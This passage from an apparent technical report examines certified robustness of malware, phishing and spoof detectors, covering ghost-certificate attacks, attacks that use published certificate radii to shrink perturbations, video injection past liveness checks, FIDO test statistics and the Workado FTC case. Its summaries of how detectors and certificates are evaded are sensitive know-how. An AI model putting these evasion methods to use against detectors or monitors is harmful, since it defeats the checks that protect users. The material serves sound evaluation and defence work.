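| Boosted trees | 0.92 | 99% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.76 | 100% | 0.93 | 74% |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 98.5% | 0.96 | 81% |

The certificate came with a large loss in detection performance. On the 40 features, the monotone network's AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one and 0.5 for guessing. One likely reason is that a monotone detector can't use evidence that a program is harmless. If large, legitimate programs tend to import many functions, an ordinary detector can lower a program's score for importing many, but a monotone one can't.

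It's also unclear how much the certificate added in practice. The ordinary network on the 40 features resisted every attack too, and the random forest resisted nearly all of them with a far better AUROC. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. The attacks had only 60 seconds each and didn't use the detectors' internals, so stronger attacks might reveal a difference in robustness between the certified detectors and the others.

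On EMBER, the monotone detectors were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. A monotone score doesn't protect against an author who can lower the features. The 40 features would have the same problem if criminals found a way to reduce one of them, so the certificate depends on the developer correctly listing what an author can do.

### Why the learned version has no general certificate

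Choosing features by hand requires expert knowledge and discards a lot of information. Gimenez and colleagues therefore developed ERDALT, a neural network that learns to combine fragile features into more robust ones. Suppose Windows offers two functions that both open files, and a malware author replaces calls to one with calls to the other. The number of calls to each function changes, but the total stays the same, so a detector that uses the total is unaffected.

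ERDALT's first layer computes such weighted sums, and the layers after it are monotone. Training uses examples of how known attacks change the features, and adjusts the weights so that none of these changes lowers any of the sums. A third proposition states that this gives a certificate when a single permitted change can alter the features in only finitely many ways and the developer knows all of them during training. If none of them lowers a sum, no series of permitted changes can lower one either, because the effects add up. Since the later layers are monotone, a flagged program then stays flagged.

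Defenders don't have a complete list of the changes real attackers might make. ERDALT was trained on 1,033 examples of altered malware, and a change that doesn't appear among them may lower one of the sums. The same change can also affect programs differently. Adding 60 non-encryption functions cuts the share of encryption functions from 25% to 10% in a program that has 10 among its 40 functions, but only from 25% to about 22% in a program that has 100 among 400. A complete list of possible changes to a feature like this could be extremely long.

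Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on EMBER, and at least one attack succeeded on 8 of the 200 programs (4%). They did better on both measures with a simpler detector, an ordinary random forest trained without any feature that a known attack had lowered. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, and no attack succeeded. This detector has no certificate either, and zero evasions in 200 programs supports an evasion rate of at most about 1.5% for attacks like those tested.

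## What a robustness certificate leaves unproved

A mail provider that buys a certified phishing filter wants to know whether the emails the filter lets through are harmless. A robustness certificate helps only if the filter's original verdict was right and senders make only the changes the certificate covers.

### A stable verdict can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate may belong to a correct or incorrect verdict, so having one doesn't reveal whether anyone has attacked the item. In their example, a classifier gives every item the same answer, which always gets 75% of the vote. Under the formula for voting on noisy copies, every item then gets a certified radius of 0.67σ, or 0.34 when σ is 0.5.

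When phishing is rare, a filter that passes every email can look excellent. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, the filter is right about 99.9% of emails, and it has a certificate for each of them because changing an email never changes its output. Yet it detects no phishing. A vendor should therefore report certified accuracy on phishing emails separately.

Certificates can still support a claim about correctness if the tester knows the correct labels. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that the share of items that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 undisguised phishing emails through a filter. The filter flags 900, and 820 of those flags have a certified radius of at least r. If senders then change each email by at most r, the filter will still flag those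 820, so it will catch at least 82% of the emails, whatever method the senders use.

However, the 82% comes from a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues suggest for this step, the true share is at least 78% with 95% confidence. This lower bound also applies only to phishing emails like those in the test. If next year's emails promise a tax refund and the filter wasn't trained on any like them, it may miss them even if they are undisguised.

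### What a certified pass means

The tester in this example started from the undisguised emails. The mail provider sees only the emails that arrive, so any certificate it computes is centered on an email the sender has already altered.

Suppose the filter passes an email with a certified radius of r. Then the filter would also pass every other version within r changes of it. If the sender made at most r changes, the original is one of those versions, so the filter would have missed it too. Mangal and colleagues prove this in general form: a certified verdict is the same as the verdict on the unaltered item, provided the change was within the bound. The table shows which emails can get a certified pass:

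| Email | Certified pass possible? |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Yes |
| Phishing that the filter would miss undisguised | Yes |
| Phishing that it would flag undisguised, changed by at most r | No |
| Phishing that it would flag undisguised, changed by more than r | Yes |

In the example, the filter missed 100 of the 1,000 phishing emails before anyone disguised them. If senders keep their changes within r, only those 100 can get a certified pass. The filter flagged another 80 without a large enough certificate, so a disguise might get them through, but never with a certified pass. A provider that blocks every email without a certified pass therefore raises the guaranteed detection rate from 82% to 90%. If senders make larger changes, all 1,000 emails could get certified passes.

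Blocking uncertified emails can block many harmless ones. If 5% of harmless emails fail to get a certificate, the provider wrongly blocks about 5,000 of every 100,000 harmless emails. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful, for instance by causing many checks to fail.

The provider also has to compute a certificate for every email as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues consider voting on noisy copies too slow for this. They prefer detectors that let the developer calculate the fastest rate at which the score can change, once and in advance. The radius is then the gap between an email's score and the threshold, divided by this rate.

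One-sided certificates suit the tester better than the provider. Lowering the threshold for random deletion gave malicious files a much larger radius, which raises the guaranteed minimum detection rate, but it cut the radius for passed files to 10 edits, so a certified pass from such a detector means very little. By contrast, if a monotone detector passes a program, it would also have passed any earlier version that the author changed only by adding to it, however large the additions. The program may still be malware that the detector would have missed even before the additions.

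### Distance and function

A certificate's value also depends on the measure of change it uses. Huang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte file covers more than 10^606 files. Most of them probably wouldn't run, since random edits tend to break a program. The radius also leaves out many disguises that criminals use. If a packer compresses a program from 250,000 bytes to 100,000 without changing what it does, the new file is at least 150,000 edits away from the old one, more than a thousand times the median radius of 137 bytes.

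Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks on their detector without limiting the number of edits. Four produced files well outside any certifiable radius. But a radius of 128 bytes exceeded the median change made by two attacks that alter only file headers, so a certificate can cover some real attacks.

A limit on features has a similar problem, because malware authors change the code, and the features change as a result. Rebuilding a program with a different compiler setting may take a few seconds and alter hundreds of features. Unless the developer can prove how far a given change to the code moves the features, a radius measured in features doesn't establish which changes to a program the classifier can withstand.

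Even for images, what a certificate covers depends heavily on how distance is measured. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 color values. If someone brightens all of them by one step on the scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice, the distance is about 1.5 by Cohen and colleagues' measure, outside a certified radius of 1. The verdict may stay the same, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that a certificate for one measure of distance can shrink drastically when converted to another, and that the loss grows with the number of values in the item.

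### Certifying transformations instead

Developers can avoid part of this problem by certifying a kind of change rather than an amount of it. Turning a photo by five degrees alters nearly every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes the whole change. Mangal and colleagues cite research that sets limits on such numbers, so a certificate might cover every rotation of up to ten degrees. For text, some researchers certify only the replacement of words by synonyms, so the classifier doesn't have to give "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" the same verdict. If each of ten words has five permitted wordings, the certificate must cover about 9.8 million versions of the sentence.

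The developer has to specify the permitted transformations, and nobody knows how to specify "any change that keeps the meaning". Mangal and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning can't be defined formally enough for a proof. A developer could have a second model judge whether two items mean the same thing, but an attacker could then try to fool both models at once. Long lists of rules are also difficult to certify. According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier method for rules that insert or delete text is feasible only for small sets of rules and works with only one type of neural network.

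Suppose a developer certifies that a phishing filter catches at least 82% of emails disguised with synonyms, and senders then start putting their messages in pictures. The certificate still holds for synonyms, but it proves nothing about pictures, where the detection rate could be zero. To cover pictures, the developer has to define the new transformation, find a proof for it and probably retrain the filter. Combinations of transformations also need their own proof. If one certificate covers rotating a photo and another covers brightening it, a photo that is both rotated and brightened may be outside both.

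A certified filter is no better prepared for a new concealment family than an uncertified one, unless its training happens to help. But it remains protected against the old family. With ordinary adversarial training, someone may later find a choice of synonyms that evades the filter, whereas a valid certificate already covers such choices.

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates for small changes as a minimum requirement and cite findings that robustness to small changes can improve robustness to other changes. The malware results give this some support. Although most of the six attacks went far beyond the certified radius, the smoothed detector resisted four of them better than the ordinary one did. Its resistance beyond that radius is an experimental result, with the same limits as any other test.

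### Ghost certificates

An attacker can also deliberately obtain a certificate for a wrong verdict. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so heavily that a certified classifier gave the images the wrong label with a large certified radius. People might notice such large changes.

In 2026, Vo, Haq and colleagues showed in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that much smaller changes can be enough. They changed only the parts of a photo that matter most to the classifier, and called the resulting false assurances ghost certificates. Their attacker has full access to the classifier and knows how much noise it uses. They tested three defenses based on voting over noisy copies of a photo: a single network, a group of three networks, and a system that removes the noise before classifying. For each defense and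 noise level, they used 100 photos that the classifier had labeled correctly and certified.

Nearly all of the attacks succeeded against the group of networks at the lowest noise level, compared with about 40% for the 2020 method. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder but still worked more than 80% of the time. The defense that removes noise was the most resistant overall, though larger changes could defeat it too. In many settings, the altered photos had certified radii about as large as the originals' or larger.

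In one example from Vo and colleagues, the original photo had a certified radius of 0.40. Their attack produced an altered version 4 units away, which got a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. Both certificates are valid. The first covers only changes of up to 0.40 to the original, and the second covers only photos within 1.23 of the altered version, so it doesn't cover the original. Vo and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't invalidate any certificate.

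Cullen and colleagues suggested that operators might use the certified radius to rank items by risk, because attacked items tend to lie close to a decision boundary and so have small radii. They warned that this was only a rule of thumb. An attacker who aims for a large radius can reverse the ranking, so that an altered photo looks safer than the original.

The experiments used photos in a thousand categories rather than malware or phishing, so the success rates may not carry over. When people compared the altered photos with those made by the older method, they picked the new ones as more natural between 58% and 74% of the time. This shows an improvement on the older method, but not that the changes are invisible.

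The attack sometimes made the classifier abstain instead, including on 84% of the photos in one setting. If the operator lets photos through when the classifier abstains, the attacker doesn't need a certificate.

### What attackers learn from certificates

A certificate also gives information to anyone who can see it. If an item has a certified radius of 0.8, an attacker knows that no smaller change can work. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses this information to find successful changes that are as small as possible.

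On a collection of small photos, at the lower of two noise levels, the new attack's median successful change had a size of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best competing attack. On ImageNet the reduction was larger, from 2.05 to 1.14, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the photos and the competing one on 82%. The certificates thus gave attackers a limited advantage, which helps only those who need to keep their changes small, unlike pirates who re-film a boxing match.

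Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential and releasing only the verdict. The operator has to hide the vote share as well, because anyone who knows it and the noise level can calculate the radius. Cullen and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could train a substitute model and study that instead, and they didn't test how well secrecy works. Their 2025 paper recommends showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

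Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a vendor's claims, but the vendor could still publish a lower bound on the detection rate at several radii, measured on a private test set. This would show buyers how robust the filter is without telling an attacker much about any particular email.

Buyers also have to trust the software that computes the certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three weaknesses in a published certifier of the fast kind, which relies on a limit on how quickly the score can change. The first was a programming error that could make the certifier miscalculate this limit for models with small weights. Someone could exploit it by posting an accurate but fragile model online, and anyone who checked the model with the certifier would conclude that it was robust. The second was also a programming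 error, and the third came from rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. The paper's remedy is a certifier whose code comes with its own mathematical proof. Cullen and colleagues call for shared, openly checked software, as already exists for some privacy tools.

### Where something enforces the limit

A certificate is most useful when something other than the detector keeps the concealing party's changes within the certified limit. A malware author can rewrite an entire file, but some concealing parties have much less freedom to make changes.

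Some people who want to hide something from a classifier can alter only part of its input. Suppose a food warehouse has 1,000 temperature loggers, and a program flags a cooling failure when more than half of them read too warm. A manager who wants to hide a failure has access to only ten loggers, because the others are in sealed units. If 900 loggers read too warm, the manager would have to alter 400 of them to change the verdict. A certificate that the verdict will hold covers anything the manager can do to the loggers, but not tampering with the computer that collects the readings.

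Short inputs are another good case, because a developer can sometimes check every possible change. Suppose the book club wants to stop members from using the murderer's 12-character name as a username. With 36 letters and digits available, there are 81,270 ways to replace one or two characters. If the developer runs the filter on all of them and it flags every one, that proves the filter catches all such replacements, without any sampling. Members could replace more characters, but other readers would then find the name harder to recognize, which would defeat the purpose of the spoiler. Inserted characters would need a separate check.

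Physical equipment can also limit how an input changes. A parcel company might use a camera to find packages with a battery warning label as they pass on a conveyor belt, where rails keep them from turning more than ten degrees. A certificate for rotations of up to ten degrees then covers every angle at which a package can pass the camera, but it doesn't apply if the sender sticks another label over the warning.

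## What a passed laboratory test proves about a product

When someone opens a bank account on a phone, the bank may ask for a selfie and compare it with the customer's passport photo. A thief with a stolen passport could hold a picture of its owner up to the camera, so the software also has to detect whether the face is live, which engineers call spoof detection. The signal to detect is the fake, which the thief conceals by mimicking a live face. Independent laboratories test such products under published rules, which describe in unusual detail the evidence behind a product certificate.

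### Species and levels of effort

*Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) is an international standard for testing spoof detection and reporting the results. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that wants to reduce the use of passwords, builds on this standard. It accredits laboratories and issues certificates, and its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the pass limits.

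Testers sort fakes into species. A species is a set of fakes made by the same method that differ only in whose face or fingerprint they copy. Photos of 15 people from one inkjet printer belong to one species, and the same photos from another model of printer can count as a second. FIDO also grades each species by the effort it takes:

| Level | Time needed | Skill needed | Example for faces | Species tested |
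|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | None | Photo from social media | 6 |
| B | Up to a week | Some | Video of the person, paper mask | 8 |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Silicone mask | 0 |

Since laboratories don't test Level C, a FIDO certificate covers only attacks that take fairly little time and money. That may be enough for unlocking a phone, but a criminal trying to empty a large account might well spend more than a week on an attack.

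For each species, the laboratory makes one fake for each of 15 people and presents it to the product ten times. This gives 150 trials per species and 2,100 across all 14. The laboratory also has to check that the fakes work, for instance by getting them past a similar product that has no spoof detection. Otherwise, the product could reject a fake only because it was badly made, and the test would count that as a success for the detector.

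Four of the eight Level B species must be tailored to the product's technology, which makes the test slightly adaptive. But the laboratory must also give the vendor the recipes and materials for all the species well before testing starts, so the vendor can tune the product to these exact fakes. The result is more like a score on a published set of tests than a score against an opponent who reacts to the finished product.

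### The pass limits and the worst species

To pass FIDO's test, a fingerprint reader or other sensor built into a device may accept at most 22 of the 150 fakes in any species (15%) for the lower certification levels, and at most 10 (7%) for the higher ones. Products that compare a selfie with an identity document must meet the 7% limit for every species and may accept at most 84 of the 2,100 fakes overall (4%). These limits come from version 4.1 of the requirements, which FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed as active in August 2026.

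The limit for each species matters because an average can hide poor performance on one species, just as it can hide poor performance on one concealment family in an audit. Suppose a product rejects every fake from 13 species but accepts half of those from the last one, say a video on a tablet. It accepts 75 of 2,100 fakes, or 3.6%, which is within the overall limit. It still fails under FIDO's rules, which allow at most 10 accepted fakes from any one species.

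For the same reason, the laboratory has to report the acceptance rate of the most successful species. Buyers may never see that rate, because the laboratory gives its report to the vendor and to FIDO, and only the vendor may pass it on. The certificate shows the level and the corresponding limit, so a fingerprint reader that accepted no fakes can hold the same 7% certificate as one that accepted ten from every species. To tell them apart, a buyer has to ask the vendor for the report.

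The limits apply to the observed rate, which is only an estimate. If a product accepts 10 of 150 fakes of one species, the true rate for that species could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. A product that really accepts 10% of one species would stay within the limit in about one test in nine. FIDO is more careful when it tests how often a product accepts strangers who don't disguise themselves. It requires the upper confidence bound to be below the limit, although at only 80% confidence.

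If trials are independent, a product that accepts 5% of the fakes in every species has an 87% chance of passing any given species, but only a 14% chance of passing all 14 species. At 3%, its chance of passing them all is 92%. A vendor that wants to be confident of passing therefore has to keep its acceptance rate much lower than 7% on most species, and FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

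An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many tries the product allows. FIDO permits up to five for selfie checks, but the laboratory counts each try separately. If each try has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who uses all five gets through about 30% of the time.

### When no fake gets through

According to The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification*, the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics put a face product by the company iProov through more than 10,000 tests, and no attack succeeded. Suppose these included the 2,100 attack trials that FIDO requires. The bound for a test without misses then depends on what counts as an independent trial:

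| What counts as one trial | Clean trials | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Each presentation of a single fake | 10 | 26% |
| Each presentation within one species | 150 | 2.0% |
| Each person within one species | 15 | 18% |
| Each presentation across all species | 2,100 | 0.14% |

The 2.0% is correct only if the ten presentations of each fake are independent. If the product always gives the same verdict on the same fake, the other nine presentations add no information, and the laboratory has in effect run 15 trials. The truth is probably in between, since FIDO wants testers to let the presentations vary naturally.

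The 0.14% applies if a thief picks one of the 14 species at random. If the thief instead picks the species on which the product is weakest, the bound for a single species applies, which is at least 2.0%.

A laboratory may sometimes record a rate of 0% after far fewer trials. If a sensor doesn't react to a material at all, the tester can stop after three fakes. Three clean trials alone would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 63%. The physical explanation is much better evidence than the count, because a fingerprint sensor that physically can't register paper won't register a fourth sheet either.

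### From tested families to new ones

The table covers only the 14 species tested. To draw a conclusion about new species, the tester has to count each species as one trial. If a product does well on all 14, the same formula gives an upper bound of 19% on the share of species that would defeat it, however many times the laboratory presented each fake.

Even this treats the 14 species as a random sample of all possible ones, and they may be much more alike than a random sample would be. FIDO has to approve the selection, but its definition of a species would let a laboratory count photos from several printers as several species. A concealment family is broader, and if the 14 species represent only five families, the bound on the share of families that would defeat the product is 45%. ISO/IEC treats the diversity of species as a statistical difficulty specific to this kind of testing and recommends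 testing in rounds to find the fakes that work best.

The same arithmetic applies to other detectors. Suppose a laboratory tests a detector of hidden AI training on 20 families of disguise, the number Rahman and Tajdari developed, and its detection rate falls below the target on 5 of them. The best estimate is that its detection rate would fall below the target on 25% of new families, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%.

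Repeating the runs doesn't narrow this interval. With 10,000 runs per family instead of 100, the laboratory would know each family's detection rate very precisely, but it would still have only 20 families. If it tested 80 families and 20 fell short, the interval would shrink to about 16% to 36%. Once the rate for each family is reasonably clear, a developer with a fixed budget should usually spend it on testing more families.

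The interval is also valid only if old and new families can be treated as random draws from the same pool. Testers tend to start with disguises that are well known or easy to make, so later ones may be harder to detect. A concealing party breaks the assumption more directly by choosing which disguise to use. If a quarter of new families defeat the detector, someone who tries five at random has a 76% chance of finding at least one that works. If only 9% do, the lower end of the interval, the chance is still 38%.

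After finding such a family, the concealing party can use it every time. The 25% is a share of families, so it is a poor guide to the share of real attacks the detector will catch.

### Injected video

A thief can also bypass the camera. In an injection attack, software feeds a recorded or computer-generated video into the system as if the camera had just filmed it. ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device, not injection. FIDO requires vendors of selfie checks to document their protection against injection, and the laboratory reviews the documentation without attempting an attack. A product can therefore reject all 2,100 fakes and still accept an injected video.

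This is a serious gap for checks that people complete at home. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that injection is much easier to repeat on a large scale than holding fakes up to a camera. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, Ingenium says that detection of physical fakes is fairly mature and that injection is the industry's main fear in 2026. Ingenium sells tests for injection, so it has an interest in this view, but the older tests do have this gap.

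Standards bodies have started to fill this gap. The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) was the only one of its kind in use in mid-2026. It doesn't cover physical fakes, which fall under the older standard. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, reached its first working draft in April 2025 and was still in development more than a year later. It will probably grade attacks by complexity, as FIDO does for physical fakes.

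The European standard ETSI 119 461, which covers remote identity checks, already requires tests for injection. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that NIST's guidelines for identity systems used by US federal agencies also require injection detection.

The new standard has to combine two traditions of testing. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, biometrics experts estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while computer security experts ask only whether they got in. The second approach seems better suited to finding an injection method that works reliably, because an attacker who succeeds once may be able to repeat the attack thousands of times. But a failed break-in attempt doesn't provide a failure rate and, as in any adaptive test, means little without a record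 of how hard the testers tried.

### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate applies to one version of a product. In principle, any change that could alter a score or the threshold, such as retraining the model or using a new camera, makes the old result doubtful. But companies update software often, and fully testing every update would be expensive and might discourage them from fixing faults.

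FIDO Alliance (2024) handles this by sorting changes according to their likely effect. For components such as fingerprint readers, its certification policy includes these rules:

| Change | What the vendor has to do |
|---|---|
| Change foreseen in a document the laboratory has reviewed | Nothing |
| Minor software change that doesn't affect matching | Justify it in a written analysis |
| Major software change that affects matching, same sensor | Have the laboratory retest with data from the earlier test |
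| Hardware change that affects performance | Get a new certificate |
| Any software change together with a new sensor | Get a new certificate |

The laboratory may reuse its old test data only if the vendor never received it, since the vendor could otherwise have trained the new software on it. Reusing the data makes retesting cheaper, but old data can't contain kinds of attack invented since it was collected. A retest on old data may therefore show that an update didn't make the product worse at detecting familiar fakes, but it can't show how well the product detects new kinds.

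A certificate can also become outdated even if the product stays the same. The text detector Pangram flagged only about a third of abstracts by a new language model until Pangram's developers updated the detector. In spoof detection, a new tool may let anybody carry out in an afternoon an attack that once needed an expert. FIDO expects to change its effort levels for this reason, and in August 2023 it added deepfake videos, which animate a person's face, to Levels A and B.

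New requirements don't cancel old certificates, and vendors can usually still choose the older version during a transition period. Version 3.0, which predates the deepfake tests, had an end date of December 2, 2024, according to FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation*. This matters little for a fingerprint reader, but a face sensor could have been certified in November 2024 without being tested against deepfakes. Buyers can check which version applied because the certificate names it. In an emergency, such as a widespread new attack, FIDO can immediately end the use of an old version for new certificates.

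Under the 2024 policy, certificates for selfie checks expire after three years, with a six-month grace period for retesting. The policy doesn't list an expiry date among the contents of a component certificate. FIDO now has a separate policy for face verification, so the terms for those products may have changed.

Three years is a long time for this kind of product because tools for making fake video have improved so quickly. The policy also requires vendors of selfie checks to report significant software updates and newly found weaknesses, and FIDO then decides whether the product needs another test. If FIDO suspends a certificate, it removes the product from its public list but doesn't announce the suspension, so a bank that checked the list only when it bought the product might never find out.

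### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

FIDO is a private organization, but some detectors will also have to meet legal requirements. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must protect it against inputs designed to make it err, which would include many disguised items.

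The article sets no minimum detection rate or number of trials. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the EU's request, are meant to supply such details. A provider that follows one can presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. These standards fell behind schedule, a main reason the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

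The postponement took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Article 15 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law.

Many detectors fall outside these groups. The list of sensitive uses includes software that detects students cheating during tests, so it may cover some detectors of machine-written text. But it excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a bank's selfie check isn't high-risk on that ground.

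The Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial, much like the foreseen changes in FIDO's policy.

### The Workado case

In the United States, a seller can face legal action for advertising a detector as better than its evidence shows. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, a seller of a detector for machine-written text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado claimed that its detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In tests, the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text.

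The FTC alleged that the model behind Workado's detector had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing text. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the training material consisted of academic abstracts and ChatGPT text, while Workado had advertised blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The case was settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

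The meaning of the 53% depends on the texts in the test. If all of them were AI-generated, it is a detection rate without a matching false-alarm rate, and the detector missed nearly half of the texts even though no one had tried to conceal their origin. The FTC's press release describes the 53% more loosely as the accuracy on general-purpose content. If half of that content was human-written, the detector did barely better than random guessing.

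To show with 95% confidence that its detector was at least 98% accurate, Workado would have needed it to classify 149 independent texts in a row correctly. That result would apply only to the kind of text in the sample. A claim about "all types" would have required a similar test for blog posts, product descriptions and every other type customers might submit, with texts from each of the language models Workado named.

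The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI crackdown continues Workado ordered to drop unsupported accuracy claims*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years and also covers detectors of AI-generated images and video.

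The order's timeliness requirement should stop Workado from relying on a test that used text from language models its customers no longer encounter. But the order binds only Workado, and it doesn't require tests against concealment. If the company advertised 98% accuracy on unaltered academic abstracts written by ChatGPT, it could support that claim with a test that included no reworded text.
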